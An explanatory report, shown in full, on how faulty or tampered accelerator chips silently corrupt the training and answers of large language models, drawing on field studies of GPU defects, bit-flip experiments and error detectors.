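# Trusting an AI model when the chip that runs it may be faulty or compromised

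## How a model depends on its accelerator

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. To answer a question, a computer starts from the question's words and does a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so companies run large models on accelerators, which are chips built for this arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which bring in roughly 80% of the market's revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does the same job with a different layout.

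Accelerators sometimes compute wrongly. Some leave the factory with a defect, and others wear out. A stray particle can change the contents of a memory cell, and so can heavy use of neighboring cells, which an attacker can cause deliberately. Someone with physical access to the device can disturb its power supply, and someone in the supply chain can alter its circuits. In all these cases, the weights that the developer trained and tested may be good, but the user gets an answer that those weights should not have produced, often with no error message.

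### The path of one answer

Llama 3 70B, an open model, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, so an operator running a chatbot on this model would have to split it across at least two such GPUs. When the service starts, the server's main processor (the CPU) copies the weights from storage into the GPUs' memory, where they stay while the service runs.

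*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes what happens when a user types a question. The CPU splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the GPU. In the first phase, prefill, the GPU runs all the question's tokens through the model at once and produces the first token of the answer. It also stores intermediate results about the conversation in a key-value cache in its memory. In the second phase, decode, the GPU produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each pass starts from the latest token and the cache, and adds to the cache. At the end, the CPU turns the answer's tokens back into text. If the output is a decision, such as A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test, the first token may already determine it.

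Within each pass the weights have to travel. On an NVIDIA GPU, data and program code move from the main memory through a smaller on-chip store, the L2 cache, to the processing blocks that carry out the instructions (an A100 has 108 of them). Inside these blocks, units called Tensor Cores multiply small grids of numbers, and more general units handle the rest. The trip on a TPU is much the same, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains: from memory to an on-chip buffer, from there to an array of multipliers, and back to memory in chunks. What the arithmetic units compute is mostly sums of products:

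y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the w's are weights, the x's are values from the previous layer, and y is one of the values passed to the next layer. A large model has dozens of layers, with thousands of such sums in each. After the last layer, the GPU has a score for every token in the vocabulary, and software either picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

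During decode, the GPU uses each weight once per token and has to fetch it again for the next. To generate a 500-token answer for a single user with Llama 3 70B, it moves about 70 terabytes of weights from memory to its arithmetic units. If a weight is damaged in memory, the GPU reads the damaged value 500 times over the course of that answer.

### What a fault can corrupt

A changed weight tends to do the most lasting damage, because it stays in memory and disturbs every later pass until someone reloads the model. Every user's answer until then may depend on it. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by flipping single bits (turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse) in three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights each. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the models solved 42.4% on average without faults. One wrong calculation during prefill, which affects only a single pass,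 lowered the average to 40.2%, and one wrong weight lowered it to 38.2%.

Intermediate values don't last as long, and most are gone after one pass. An entry in the key-value cache lasts for the whole conversation, and as the cache grows, more data is exposed to faults or tampering. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put the cache's size at 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. Even a momentary error can affect the rest of an answer if it changes a token, because the model builds on the tokens it has already produced. If the right token still gets the highest score, the error may have no further effect.

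The arithmetic units can also make errors even when the memory works correctly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their memory was protected by error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair or detect flipped bits, and the errors came from the circuits that calculate. Whether a GPU erred depended on the numbers it processed and on which unit processed them; the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the Tensor Cores.

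A model also depends on the chip to handle control data correctly. These are the addresses, counts and indices that determine which numbers the chip fetches and where it puts the results. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in the instructions of language models running on an A100 and examined 200 cases in which the run finished normally with a wrong output. Numerical errors accounted for 89% of them. In the other 11%, the GPU used a wrong address, so it either read from the wrong place or wrote a correct value to the wrong place. A badly damaged address usually crashes the program, which is fairly safe because no answer comes out.

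Crashes can mislead investigators. In one ByteDance case, a GPU miscounted how many tokens would go to each part of a model, so the program reserved the wrong amount of memory and later crashed at a correct line of code. In another, a GPU miscalculated the remainder that should have kept token numbers within the vocabulary, and the program read past the end of a table.

### One weight in bfloat16

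How much harm a flipped bit does to a number depends on how the chip writes numbers down. A common format for AI models is bfloat16, which Google proposed. It has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction (the detail). *BF16*, an online reference to the format, gives the rule for ordinary values:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

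A weight of 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 126 and fraction 0, because 2^(−1) × 1 = 0.5. Flipping one bit of it can give very different results:

| Flipped bit | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01111110 | 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11111110 | 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

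The fraction flip changes the weight by less than 1%, which has little effect on a sum of thousands of products. The sign flip changes the weight by 1, which may or may not matter. The exponent flip multiplies the weight by 2^128. Multiplying that weight by an input of 2 then exceeds the largest number the format can hold, so the product becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or dividing one by the other, gives "not a number", which marks an undefined result, and every later sum that includes it also becomes "not a number". The same flip of the top exponent bit turns a weight of 1.0 directly into infinity, but it turns 2.0 into 0.

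Experiments support this ordering. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the intermediate values of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, using float16, an older 16-bit format. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered the model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. Chai and colleagues traced one wrong output to a flip that had turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37, but later steps in the model often masked a changed sign. Training seems to behave similarly, at least on a small scale. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that only faults in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the training of a model with 60 million weights.

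Bfloat16 is rather vulnerable to bit flips because it was deliberately given a large exponent range. The mathematician Nick Higham explained in *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) that this range reflects the finding that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the fraction. Float16 has only five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, far below the roughly 10^38 that the same flip produces in bfloat16. An eight-bit integer always stays within its range of 256 values. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in integers, then in float16, then in the 32-bit format float32, and worst in bfloat16.

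Treating a fault as a single bit flip is also a simplification. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, took its error patterns from faults in a chip's circuits and notes that such a fault need not reach the software as one flipped bit. Still, the example of 0.5 shows that the effect of a bit flip on a model depends on where the flip falls.

### Four sources of trouble

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. Strictly, the term also covers errors caused by an attack, but engineers mostly use it for accidents. Meta (2025) often traces such errors in its data centres to silicon defects. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, argue that too many defective chips get through manufacturers' tests.

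The other three sources usually involve deliberate action by a person. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Fault injection means causing hardware errors on purpose, to attack a device or to test it. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Most of the table's information on these three comes from *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024).

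| Source | Cause | Does anyone intend it? | Access needed | Does it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | Manufacturing defects, ageing circuits, radiation | No | None | A particle strike is a one-off; a defective chip errs repeatedly, though not every time |
| Rowhammer | Interference between neighbouring rows of memory cells | Yes, in an attack | A program that can use the memory heavily; no physical contact | Flipped bits stay until something rewrites the data |
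| Physical fault injection | Disturbed power or clock signal, electromagnetic pulses, lasers | Yes | Usually hands on the device; sometimes remote, on shared chips | The disturbance passes, but altered data can remain in memory |
| Hardware trojan | Malicious circuit | Yes | A place in the chip's design or manufacture | Permanent, though it may lie dormant |

What a repair can achieve depends on the last column. Reloading the weights undoes a Rowhammer flip, but it doesn't fix a worn-out multiplier or remove an extra circuit. Surveys of attacks on AI hardware usually also include side channels. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, by Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, for instance, lists them alongside fault injection and trojans. A side channel leaks secrets, for example through a chip's power consumption, which is a serious privacy problem but doesn't change the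 model's answer.

### What makes an output trustworthy

Here, an output is trustworthy if it matches what sound hardware would have given, or if someone notices the mismatch before anyone acts on it. A faulty chip is therefore tolerable as long as the system stops or repeats the calculation in time. The definition does not require the answer to be true, because hardware checks can't correct factual errors that a model makes on flawless chips, such as getting the capital of Australia wrong.

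Two healthy GPUs may produce slightly different results, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To compare GPUs bit for bit, Zheng and colleagues first had to fix the random seeds and the order in which the machines combined their results. This did not measurably slow ByteDance's training runs. Chai and colleagues instead compare finished answers and count any changed token as an error. This standard is strict, since even a harmless synonym counts as an error, but a program can check for identical tokens far more easily than it can judge whether a change is harmless.

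A model that does well on thousands of test questions may still give bad answers in service. The test shows only how the model answered those questions, on the chips used for the test, at that time. The service may use other chips, or the same ones a year later, and an attacker can alter a weight the day after the test.

Even a test on the chip itself would also miss some faults. Zheng and colleagues retested their defective GPUs with the workloads that had exposed them. Some GPUs failed every time, while at the other extreme the error recurred in about one run in 100 million. At that rate, ten thousand repetitions would have roughly a one in ten thousand chance of showing it. The standard stress tests, which use artificial workloads, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. A trojan is even harder to detect, because its designer can make the trigger so rare that ordinary functional tests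 never set it off, as Lee and colleagues note.

Even when a test turns up a wrong answer, the answer may not show whether the chip caused it, because models also make mistakes on sound hardware. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspected a GPU.

Any check of the hardware must itself run on hardware. A program that compares the answers of two GPUs, for example, runs on a CPU, and CPUs also suffer silent errors. Another device could check the CPU, but then that device would need checking. The chain of checks has to end at a component that everyone assumes is correct, which engineers call the root of trust. The US standards institute NIST defines *roots of trust* in its glossary as "A starting point that is implicitly trusted", and a longer definition there adds that such components must be secure by design. This is necessary because if the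 root is faulty or compromised, none of the checks that depend on it can be trusted to reveal the problem.

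## How often GPUs compute wrongly, and why

The early large-scale reports of silent data corruption concerned CPUs. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described tests that Facebook ran on hundreds of thousands of machines. Some processors gave wrong results that their own error reporting missed, and engineers could take months to track down such an error. Google engineers described the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count*.

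Silent corruption seems to be more common in accelerators. Meta reports that bit flips from radiation had fallen to about one fault per million devices, while silent corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, a higher rate that it links to the denser silicon of accelerators. Meta gives no time period, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an order of magnitude.

### Counts from large training runs

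Most of the better numbers come from training, where thousands of chips work on one job for weeks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them (1.4%) to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days, or roughly one per 3.5 million hours of GPU time.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which 37 of 678 interruptions (5.5%) were classed as "numerics/silent data corruption". That is a higher share than in the earlier job, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the newer category also includes jobs that stopped with "not a number". Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, so a few bad machines were failing repeatedly.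 Each investigation took several hours to several days.

Google's figures are for its TPUs. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google called silent corruption extremely rare but expected it to affect training every week or two, given the number of chips. When Google trained the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. That figure leaves out any corrupted steps whose measurements looked normal.

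Counting symptoms can also overstate how often chips compute wrongly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 148 "not a number" incidents in three months, across 778,135 training jobs. Faulty chips can cause these, but so can bad data and programming errors. Of four such incidents in ByteDance's larger jobs in one month, three came from the infrastructure, which includes software as well as hardware, and one came from the users' code.

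Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by checking the calculations directly, as described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They ran a detection system called AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours in ByteDance training jobs that used up to around 10,000 GPUs. It confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 showed up as training failures, so a count based on interruptions, like Meta's, would probably have missed the other 15.

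The count of 18 is a minimum because AEGIS checked only a sample of the large matrix multiplications, to save time, and skipped some smaller operations. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check, and Lei and colleagues say they can't rule out further cases.

The rate also fell over time, from thirteen incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, after engineers had begun removing the faulty GPUs. An operator that has never looked for such GPUs will therefore probably have a higher rate of incidents than ByteDance's average. If all the hours came from a single pool of 10,000 GPUs, 13 faulty ones would be 1.3 per thousand, which is a very rough check on Meta's estimate.

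### Errors that come and go on the same chip

A faulty GPU may compute correctly nearly all the time. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small public language model, 50 times with identical settings on a chip with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that operation about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but when the chip failed, it returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

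In replays by Zheng and colleagues, chips' failure rates ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million.

Whether an error appears depends partly on the input numbers. Different numbers use different paths through a circuit, so a defect causes errors only when the data reach it. When Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs of the failing multiplication up and down, errors appeared only in certain ranges. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with 32-bit matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs. Two made errors in every input range, and the third only in certain ranges. The third chip's results were also off by less than 0.001 on average, small enough for later steps in the model to absorb.

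Whether a defective GPU makes errors can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested six formats on four of ByteDance's defective GPUs, which had first shown errors in matrix multiplication. All four computed correctly in bfloat16 and float16 but made errors in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Two also made errors in eight-bit integers and in TF32, a reduced-precision format. A plausible reason, according to the study, is that high-precision units are larger and contain more transistors that can go wrong.

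GPUs can also make errors in 16-bit arithmetic. Lei and colleagues found one that made errors in bfloat16 matrix multiplications. The wrong values formed a regular pattern across the output, mostly in groups of four neighbouring numbers, and all came from one of the chip's many execution units. Only that unit's matrix circuits were at fault, since its general-purpose circuits handled the same inputs correctly.

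Every incident that AEGIS detected could be reproduced on the same GPU. During training, errors returned after anywhere from seconds to days. Restarting the machine may only hide the problem for a while. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU in which a diagnostic tool had found a memory fault. The GPU then passed every offline test, but a month later the silent errors came back and the tool reported the same fault again.

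### Ageing, defects and radiation

ByteDance's records suggest that not all GPU faults come from the factory, so thorough testing of new chips would solve only part of the problem. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 25% failed tests before deployment. Another 25% showed their first error within two months of entering service, another 10% within six months, and 40% after around a year. That last group is only about nine chips. The timeline also ends at about one year, so it can't show what happens to older hardware.

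The GPU vendor's analysis suggested that intensive computation repeatedly stresses the circuits, gradually changing their electrical resistance until they begin to make arithmetic errors. The damage is irreversible, and once a GPU had begun to make silent errors, its error rate usually rose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is wear rather than faulty manufacture, but that the timing will vary with the GPU generation, cooling, workload and maintenance.

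Some of the late failures in ByteDance's timeline may have been factory defects that took time to show. Meta says that silent errors, which it often traces to silicon defects, can go unnoticed for long periods. The timeline is therefore compatible with Mitra and colleagues' argument that too many defective chips escape factory tests.

Operating conditions also affect how often GPUs compute wrongly. Meta lists voltage, clock frequency and temperature among the factors, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* adds stress from the workload. But an operator can't find defective GPUs by checking for high temperatures. Zheng and colleagues saw no unusual temperatures or clock speeds on the defective GPUs, whose error records and performance counters also looked the same as those of healthy ones.

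Radiation seems to explain few of the known cases. Zheng and colleagues' evidence for this is weak, because they confirmed a GPU as defective by reproducing its error, and an error from a single particle strike can't be reproduced. Lei and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because AEGIS compares two runs of the same calculation or repeats a suspicious one, so it could also have caught one-off errors. Yet every incident it found was reproducible on the same GPU, which points to a lasting fault.

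Most of the faults were in the circuits that calculate, which error-correcting memory does not protect. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) also names unprotected logic as a remaining source of silent errors. Lei and colleagues found one exception, in which a single bit in a GPU's main memory flipped after the training program saved a number and before it read the number back. The error-correcting code did not catch the error, and they suspect that the protection itself had failed. They saw no silent errors from communication between GPUs, perhaps because those links have several layers of checks.

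### Why standard tests miss many faulty GPUs

Operators normally screen GPUs with the vendor's diagnostic programs or with stress tests that keep the chip busy with artificial calculations. Estimates of how many faulty GPUs these tests find vary widely, even within ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues compared other tests on cases confirmed as faulty. By the time they submitted their study, the company's diagnosis system, SDCHUNTER, had identified 40 defective GPUs in production. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had made silent errors. They also quote an older figure of about 70%, which they attribute to Wan and colleagues.

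| Source of the estimate | Test | Faulty hardware tested | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | GPUs confirmed as defective in production | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, a stress test | The same | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | The same | 37.5% |
| Wan and colleagues, as quoted by Lei and colleagues | Vendor diagnostics | Faulty GPUs in earlier ByteDance production | About 70% |
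| Lei and colleagues | Vendor diagnostics | Eight machines that had passed screening and later made errors | 2 of 8 |

Eight machines are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the diagnostics found 70% of such machines, they would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the strict stress testing that the eight went through before they entered the training cluster. Suppose a test finds 70 of the 100 faulty GPUs in a batch, and the operator removes them. The remaining 30 are the ones that this kind of test is bad at finding, so running it again will find far fewer than 70% of them.

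The same explanation probably accounts for much of Zheng and colleagues' result, since three-quarters of the GPUs in their study first showed errors after deployment. If so, the figures don't contradict each other, because a figure like 70% describes a mixed batch that still includes the faults that are easy to detect, while the lower figures describe the faults left in a fleet after screening. All of these figures leave out faulty GPUs that no method has caught, so the true shares are probably lower.

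The tests miss faults mainly because they can try only a tiny fraction of the calculations a GPU may have to do. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs. Testing them all on one multiplier, at a billion pairs a second, would take nearly 600 years, and a GPU has thousands of multipliers and does many other operations. Zheng and colleagues found that some faults appeared only in particular programs, such as those that calculate attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another.

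Time also limits testing. Lei and colleagues estimate that a thorough diagnostic takes several hours per GPU, and an error that occurs once in many millions of runs can easily go undetected for that long. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines in one case. A GPU can also pass a test and develop a fault later. Meta's *Silent errors* (2022) describes server faults that appeared between two rounds of testing, or only when the machine switched between operating modes. One of Meta's test programs now covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, which the company considers too slow for some faults.

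Monitoring a defective GPU closely can make its errors harder to reproduce. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chips. Some GPUs are therefore suspected of being faulty, but the fault can't be confirmed. AEGIS flagged one such GPU six times in a month, and the existing offline tools never reproduced the fault.

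### The missing numbers for inference

All the rates above come from training. No comparable public figure exists for inference, where the model answers users and a wrong result reaches them directly. Meta warns that one faulty device can affect thousands of users but gives no rate. NVIDIA calls the effect of silent errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood" in the abstract of its talk *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*.

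Errors are harder to notice when a model is in use (inference) than during training. A training job's recorded progress should follow a fairly smooth curve, and engineers can return to a saved state and run the same steps again. A chatbot's answer to a new question has no such reference. Meta says that anomaly detectors can pick up large deviations in inference, but that smaller ones require extensive debugging.

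The incident rate in inference could be much higher or lower than in training, because inference runs different programs on different data, and both strongly affect whether a fault appears. At the training rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have slightly more than one incident a day. Each incident that Lei and colleagues counted was also an error that AEGIS caught, after which ByteDance could remove the GPU. Without such a check, the GPU would stay in service, and nobody would know how many wrong answers it had produced.

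Even for training, the detailed evidence is narrow. Both of the 2026 field studies come from ByteDance, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how large a fleet their 23 GPUs came from, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from their study. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes the error patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored. Its own data come from injecting faults into the circuits of a simulated GPU over three million simulator-hours.

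## What silent errors do to training and to answers

Training repeats the same steps many times. Each time, a program gives the model a new batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss), and calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. An optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly. Each repetition starts with the weights from the previous one, so an error that reaches the weights stays in the model unless later steps happen to correct it.

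### Training on faulty servers

Researchers usually study silent errors by injecting artificial ones, because defective chips are rare and hard to obtain. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead used 15 servers, each with several accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent errors. They paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at the same time. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

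They measured the damage at three levels. At the lowest level, they compared the two servers after every attention and feed-forward block (the main parts of each layer) and overwrote the faulty server's numbers with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. At the next level, they let errors build up over one full training step, compared the gradients, and then reset the weights. At the highest level, they let errors build up over a whole training run.

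In the block-by-block comparison, 12 of the 15 servers made errors. On the worst server, an average of nearly 3% of the numbers coming out of the attention blocks were wrong; on several others, fewer than one in 100 million were. Some wrong numbers were off by more than 100 times the correct value. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches. These counts are probably too low, because the constant comparisons left the accelerators less busy, and they made fewer errors when they were less busy. One server that rarely made errors in this test had wrong gradients at every step when the comparisons were less frequent.

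The gradients suffered less than one might expect. In the worst case, the error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

Over a whole run, the loss on all the faulty servers looked the same as on the healthy ones, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy servers' weights. One server made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too. Most servers drifted at similar speeds, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only push the run onto a slightly different path, and that further training then widens the gap.

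A model with different weights isn't necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower task. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and these models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have after reshuffling the training data.

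The one severe failure occurred on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. The loss on one server jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question wrong. The healthy server's model scored 90.8%, and the original model scored 56.3% without fine-tuning. On other servers, the loss jumped in the middle of the run, which left enough time to recover. An ordinary accuracy test would catch the CosmosQA failure but probably not the drifted models, though there is also little evidence that the drift made them worse.

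A faulty server does more harm when training is unstable. With a low learning rate (the setting that controls how far the optimizer moves the weights), pre-training runs on 12 faulty servers ended with a loss at most 0.17% above a healthy server's. At ten times that rate, one run collapsed and several others ended clearly worse, although the healthy server did better at the higher rate. Much of the danger was early in training. When the runs started from a copy saved on a healthy server at step 2,000, the high learning rate did almost no harm. Model size also mattered. One server trained the standard model without any errors, but a run with wider layers ended in invalid values ("not a number"), and skipping the affected steps did not save it.

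All these experiments ran entirely on one faulty server. A large job averages the gradients of many servers, so a 5% error on one server in 100 would shrink to roughly 0.05%. But averaging doesn't help much when a number is wrong by a factor of 10^20. Lei and colleagues show a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs in which a silent error caused visible spikes in the gradient and the loss. The spikes were gone after engineers removed the GPU and resumed the job.

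### Ten runs from one checkpoint

The bursts that Ma and colleagues saw can confuse engineers. Zheng and colleagues describe a ByteDance training job in which the loss spiked. Engineers restarted the job on the same cluster from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The second run spiked much like the first, as it would with a software bug. Runs 3 and 4 finished without trouble, but runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked at completely different steps.

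A bug in the code would normally appear at the same point each time. These spikes were scattered, with random and very large gradients, which suggested faulty arithmetic circuits instead. The engineers stopped the job and took the suspect servers offline to find the faulty GPU. If they had tried only runs 3 and 4, they could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Repeating runs like this takes a lot of computing when errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU visibly disturbs the loss only once in 10,000 steps, finding that GPU by ordinary reruns takes nearly three times as much computing as training the whole model. By then, ten or more saved checkpoints may already be damaged.

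### Which errors do harm

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, helps explain such spikes. The researchers trained small models on a single GPU while flipping bits in the inputs of its matrix multiplications. The effect depended on which bit was flipped and, to a large degree, on when in the training step the error occurred.

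Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. Errors in the forward pass had little lasting effect. They occasionally caused a small jump in the loss, which disappeared at once. Errors in the backward pass went straight into the gradient. Its size was normally about 2, but some errors raised it to between 100 and 10^19, or to infinity. All the runs with injected errors, including those where the errors seemed harmless, ended with different weights from the clean run.

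The frequency of errors also mattered. After 1,000 steps, a model with 60 million weights had a loss of 4.30 without errors. With errors in one sensitive operation, the loss was 7.38 when they occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand. The model can apparently recover from an occasional bad step if enough good ones follow.

Training programs usually protect themselves against huge gradients by clipping them. If the gradient is larger than a set limit, the program shrinks it:

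clipped gradient = gradient × (limit ÷ size of gradient)

Gradient clipping prevented most of the damage in the experiments, but it fails if an error makes the gradient's size infinite. Clipping multiplies a gradient that is too large by the limit divided by its size. When the size is infinite, that ratio is zero and the whole gradient disappears. The optimizer learns nothing from that batch and keeps moving in the direction of earlier steps. In a job that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could waste the work of all the others for that step, though Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

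Without clipping, the result can be worse. The common optimizer AdamW divides each adjustment by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. One enormous gradient can make that average infinite. It then stays infinite, so every later adjustment to the affected weights is zero. In one experiment, a single corrupted gradient stopped training this way.

### Repeating the suspicious steps

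Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that looks for harmful adjustments to the weights and ignores errors that seem harmless. After each step t, it calculates R_t, the typical size of the adjustments (their root mean square) in whichever group of weights moved the most. It raises an alarm if R changes too abruptly:

|R_t − R_(t−1)| > μ ÷ (α × √ΔG_t)

Here μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔG_t is the rise in the gradient's size since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. The more the gradient has grown, the smaller the change in R needed to trigger an alarm. An infinite or undefined gradient always triggers one. After an alarm, the program repeats the step with the same data and starting weights.

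Researchers trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps and injected errors about once every 100 steps, each time for one to five consecutive steps.

| Weights in the model | Loss without errors | Loss with errors | Loss with errors and detector | Seconds per step, without and with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.93 and 3.95 |
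| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 11.61 and 11.68 |

Without the detector, the errors set the models back 3,000 to 4,000 steps, even though the differences in loss look small. With the detector, the loss returned to its normal level, and the run took about 1% longer. At the chosen sensitivity, the detector raised no false alarms in the clean runs.

These results are probably somewhat better than the detector would achieve in real training. The researchers chose the operations in which errors do the most damage, and they switched the errors off while the program repeated a step. A real faulty GPU may repeat its mistake, as some at ByteDance did in every replay, and then the repeated step is wrong as well. The researchers also injected errors far more often than real GPUs make them, and they didn't try the detector on a job spread over many GPUs.

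The detector also can catch an error only after it has reached the gradient. A newer method, *TrainSDC* (2026), checks the forward pass too, and repeats a suspicious step before the optimizer changes any weights. In tests on two small models, it caught 71% of the injected forward-pass errors in one and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught only about 40% of errors that affected ten numbers, but around 80% of those that affected 100,000. Missing the smaller errors may not matter much, because forward-pass errors had little lasting effect in the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues.

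### Wrong answers from a finished model

Once training is over, the weights no longer change, so a single wrong calculation can't damage the model permanently. Usually it doesn't change the answer either. When Chai and colleagues flipped one bit in a GPU instruction, about 70% to 85% of runs still gave the correct output, depending on the model. The rest crashed or gave a wrong output. With eight flipped bits, more than 75% of runs failed in one of these ways.

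In the largest study of such errors, *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million errors into open models, one per answer, and scored the results on nine sets of tasks. They assumed that error-correcting memory would repair single flipped bits, so each of their memory errors flipped two bits in the same weight. On average, the models' scores fell by 2.28%. The worst drop was 13.09%, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with memory errors on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

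Here too, memory errors did more harm than calculation errors. A wrong intermediate result at first affects only one token, and the next normalization, which brings a layer's numbers back to a standard scale, often corrects it. A wrong weight affects every token at once, so the error spreads much further before anything can dampen it. Huang and colleagues found that errors in the early and middle layers also tend to fade, while errors in the last three or four layers have little chance to fade before the model picks a token.

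Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to the maths problems into distorted text, with repeated or meaningless tokens, and text that read normally but contained a mistake. In one example of the second kind, a plus sign in the second step of a solution became a minus sign, which led to a wrong result. Memory errors produced distorted text in 13.28% of outputs, and calculation errors did so in only about 1%. Plausible mistakes outnumbered distorted answers in most of the tests, the exception being Qwen2.5-7B with memory errors. This is a problem for users, who will notice gibberish but may well trust a readable solution with one wrong sign.

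### Why some answers are more fragile

Long answers give an error more chances to spread. In tests by Sun and colleagues, scores fell by 1.65% on multiple-choice questions and by 3.2% on tasks that required writing text. The first token usually settles the answer to a multiple-choice question. Huang and colleagues found that a calculation error at that token lowered average accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 83.7% to 79.5%, while an error during later tokens had no effect.

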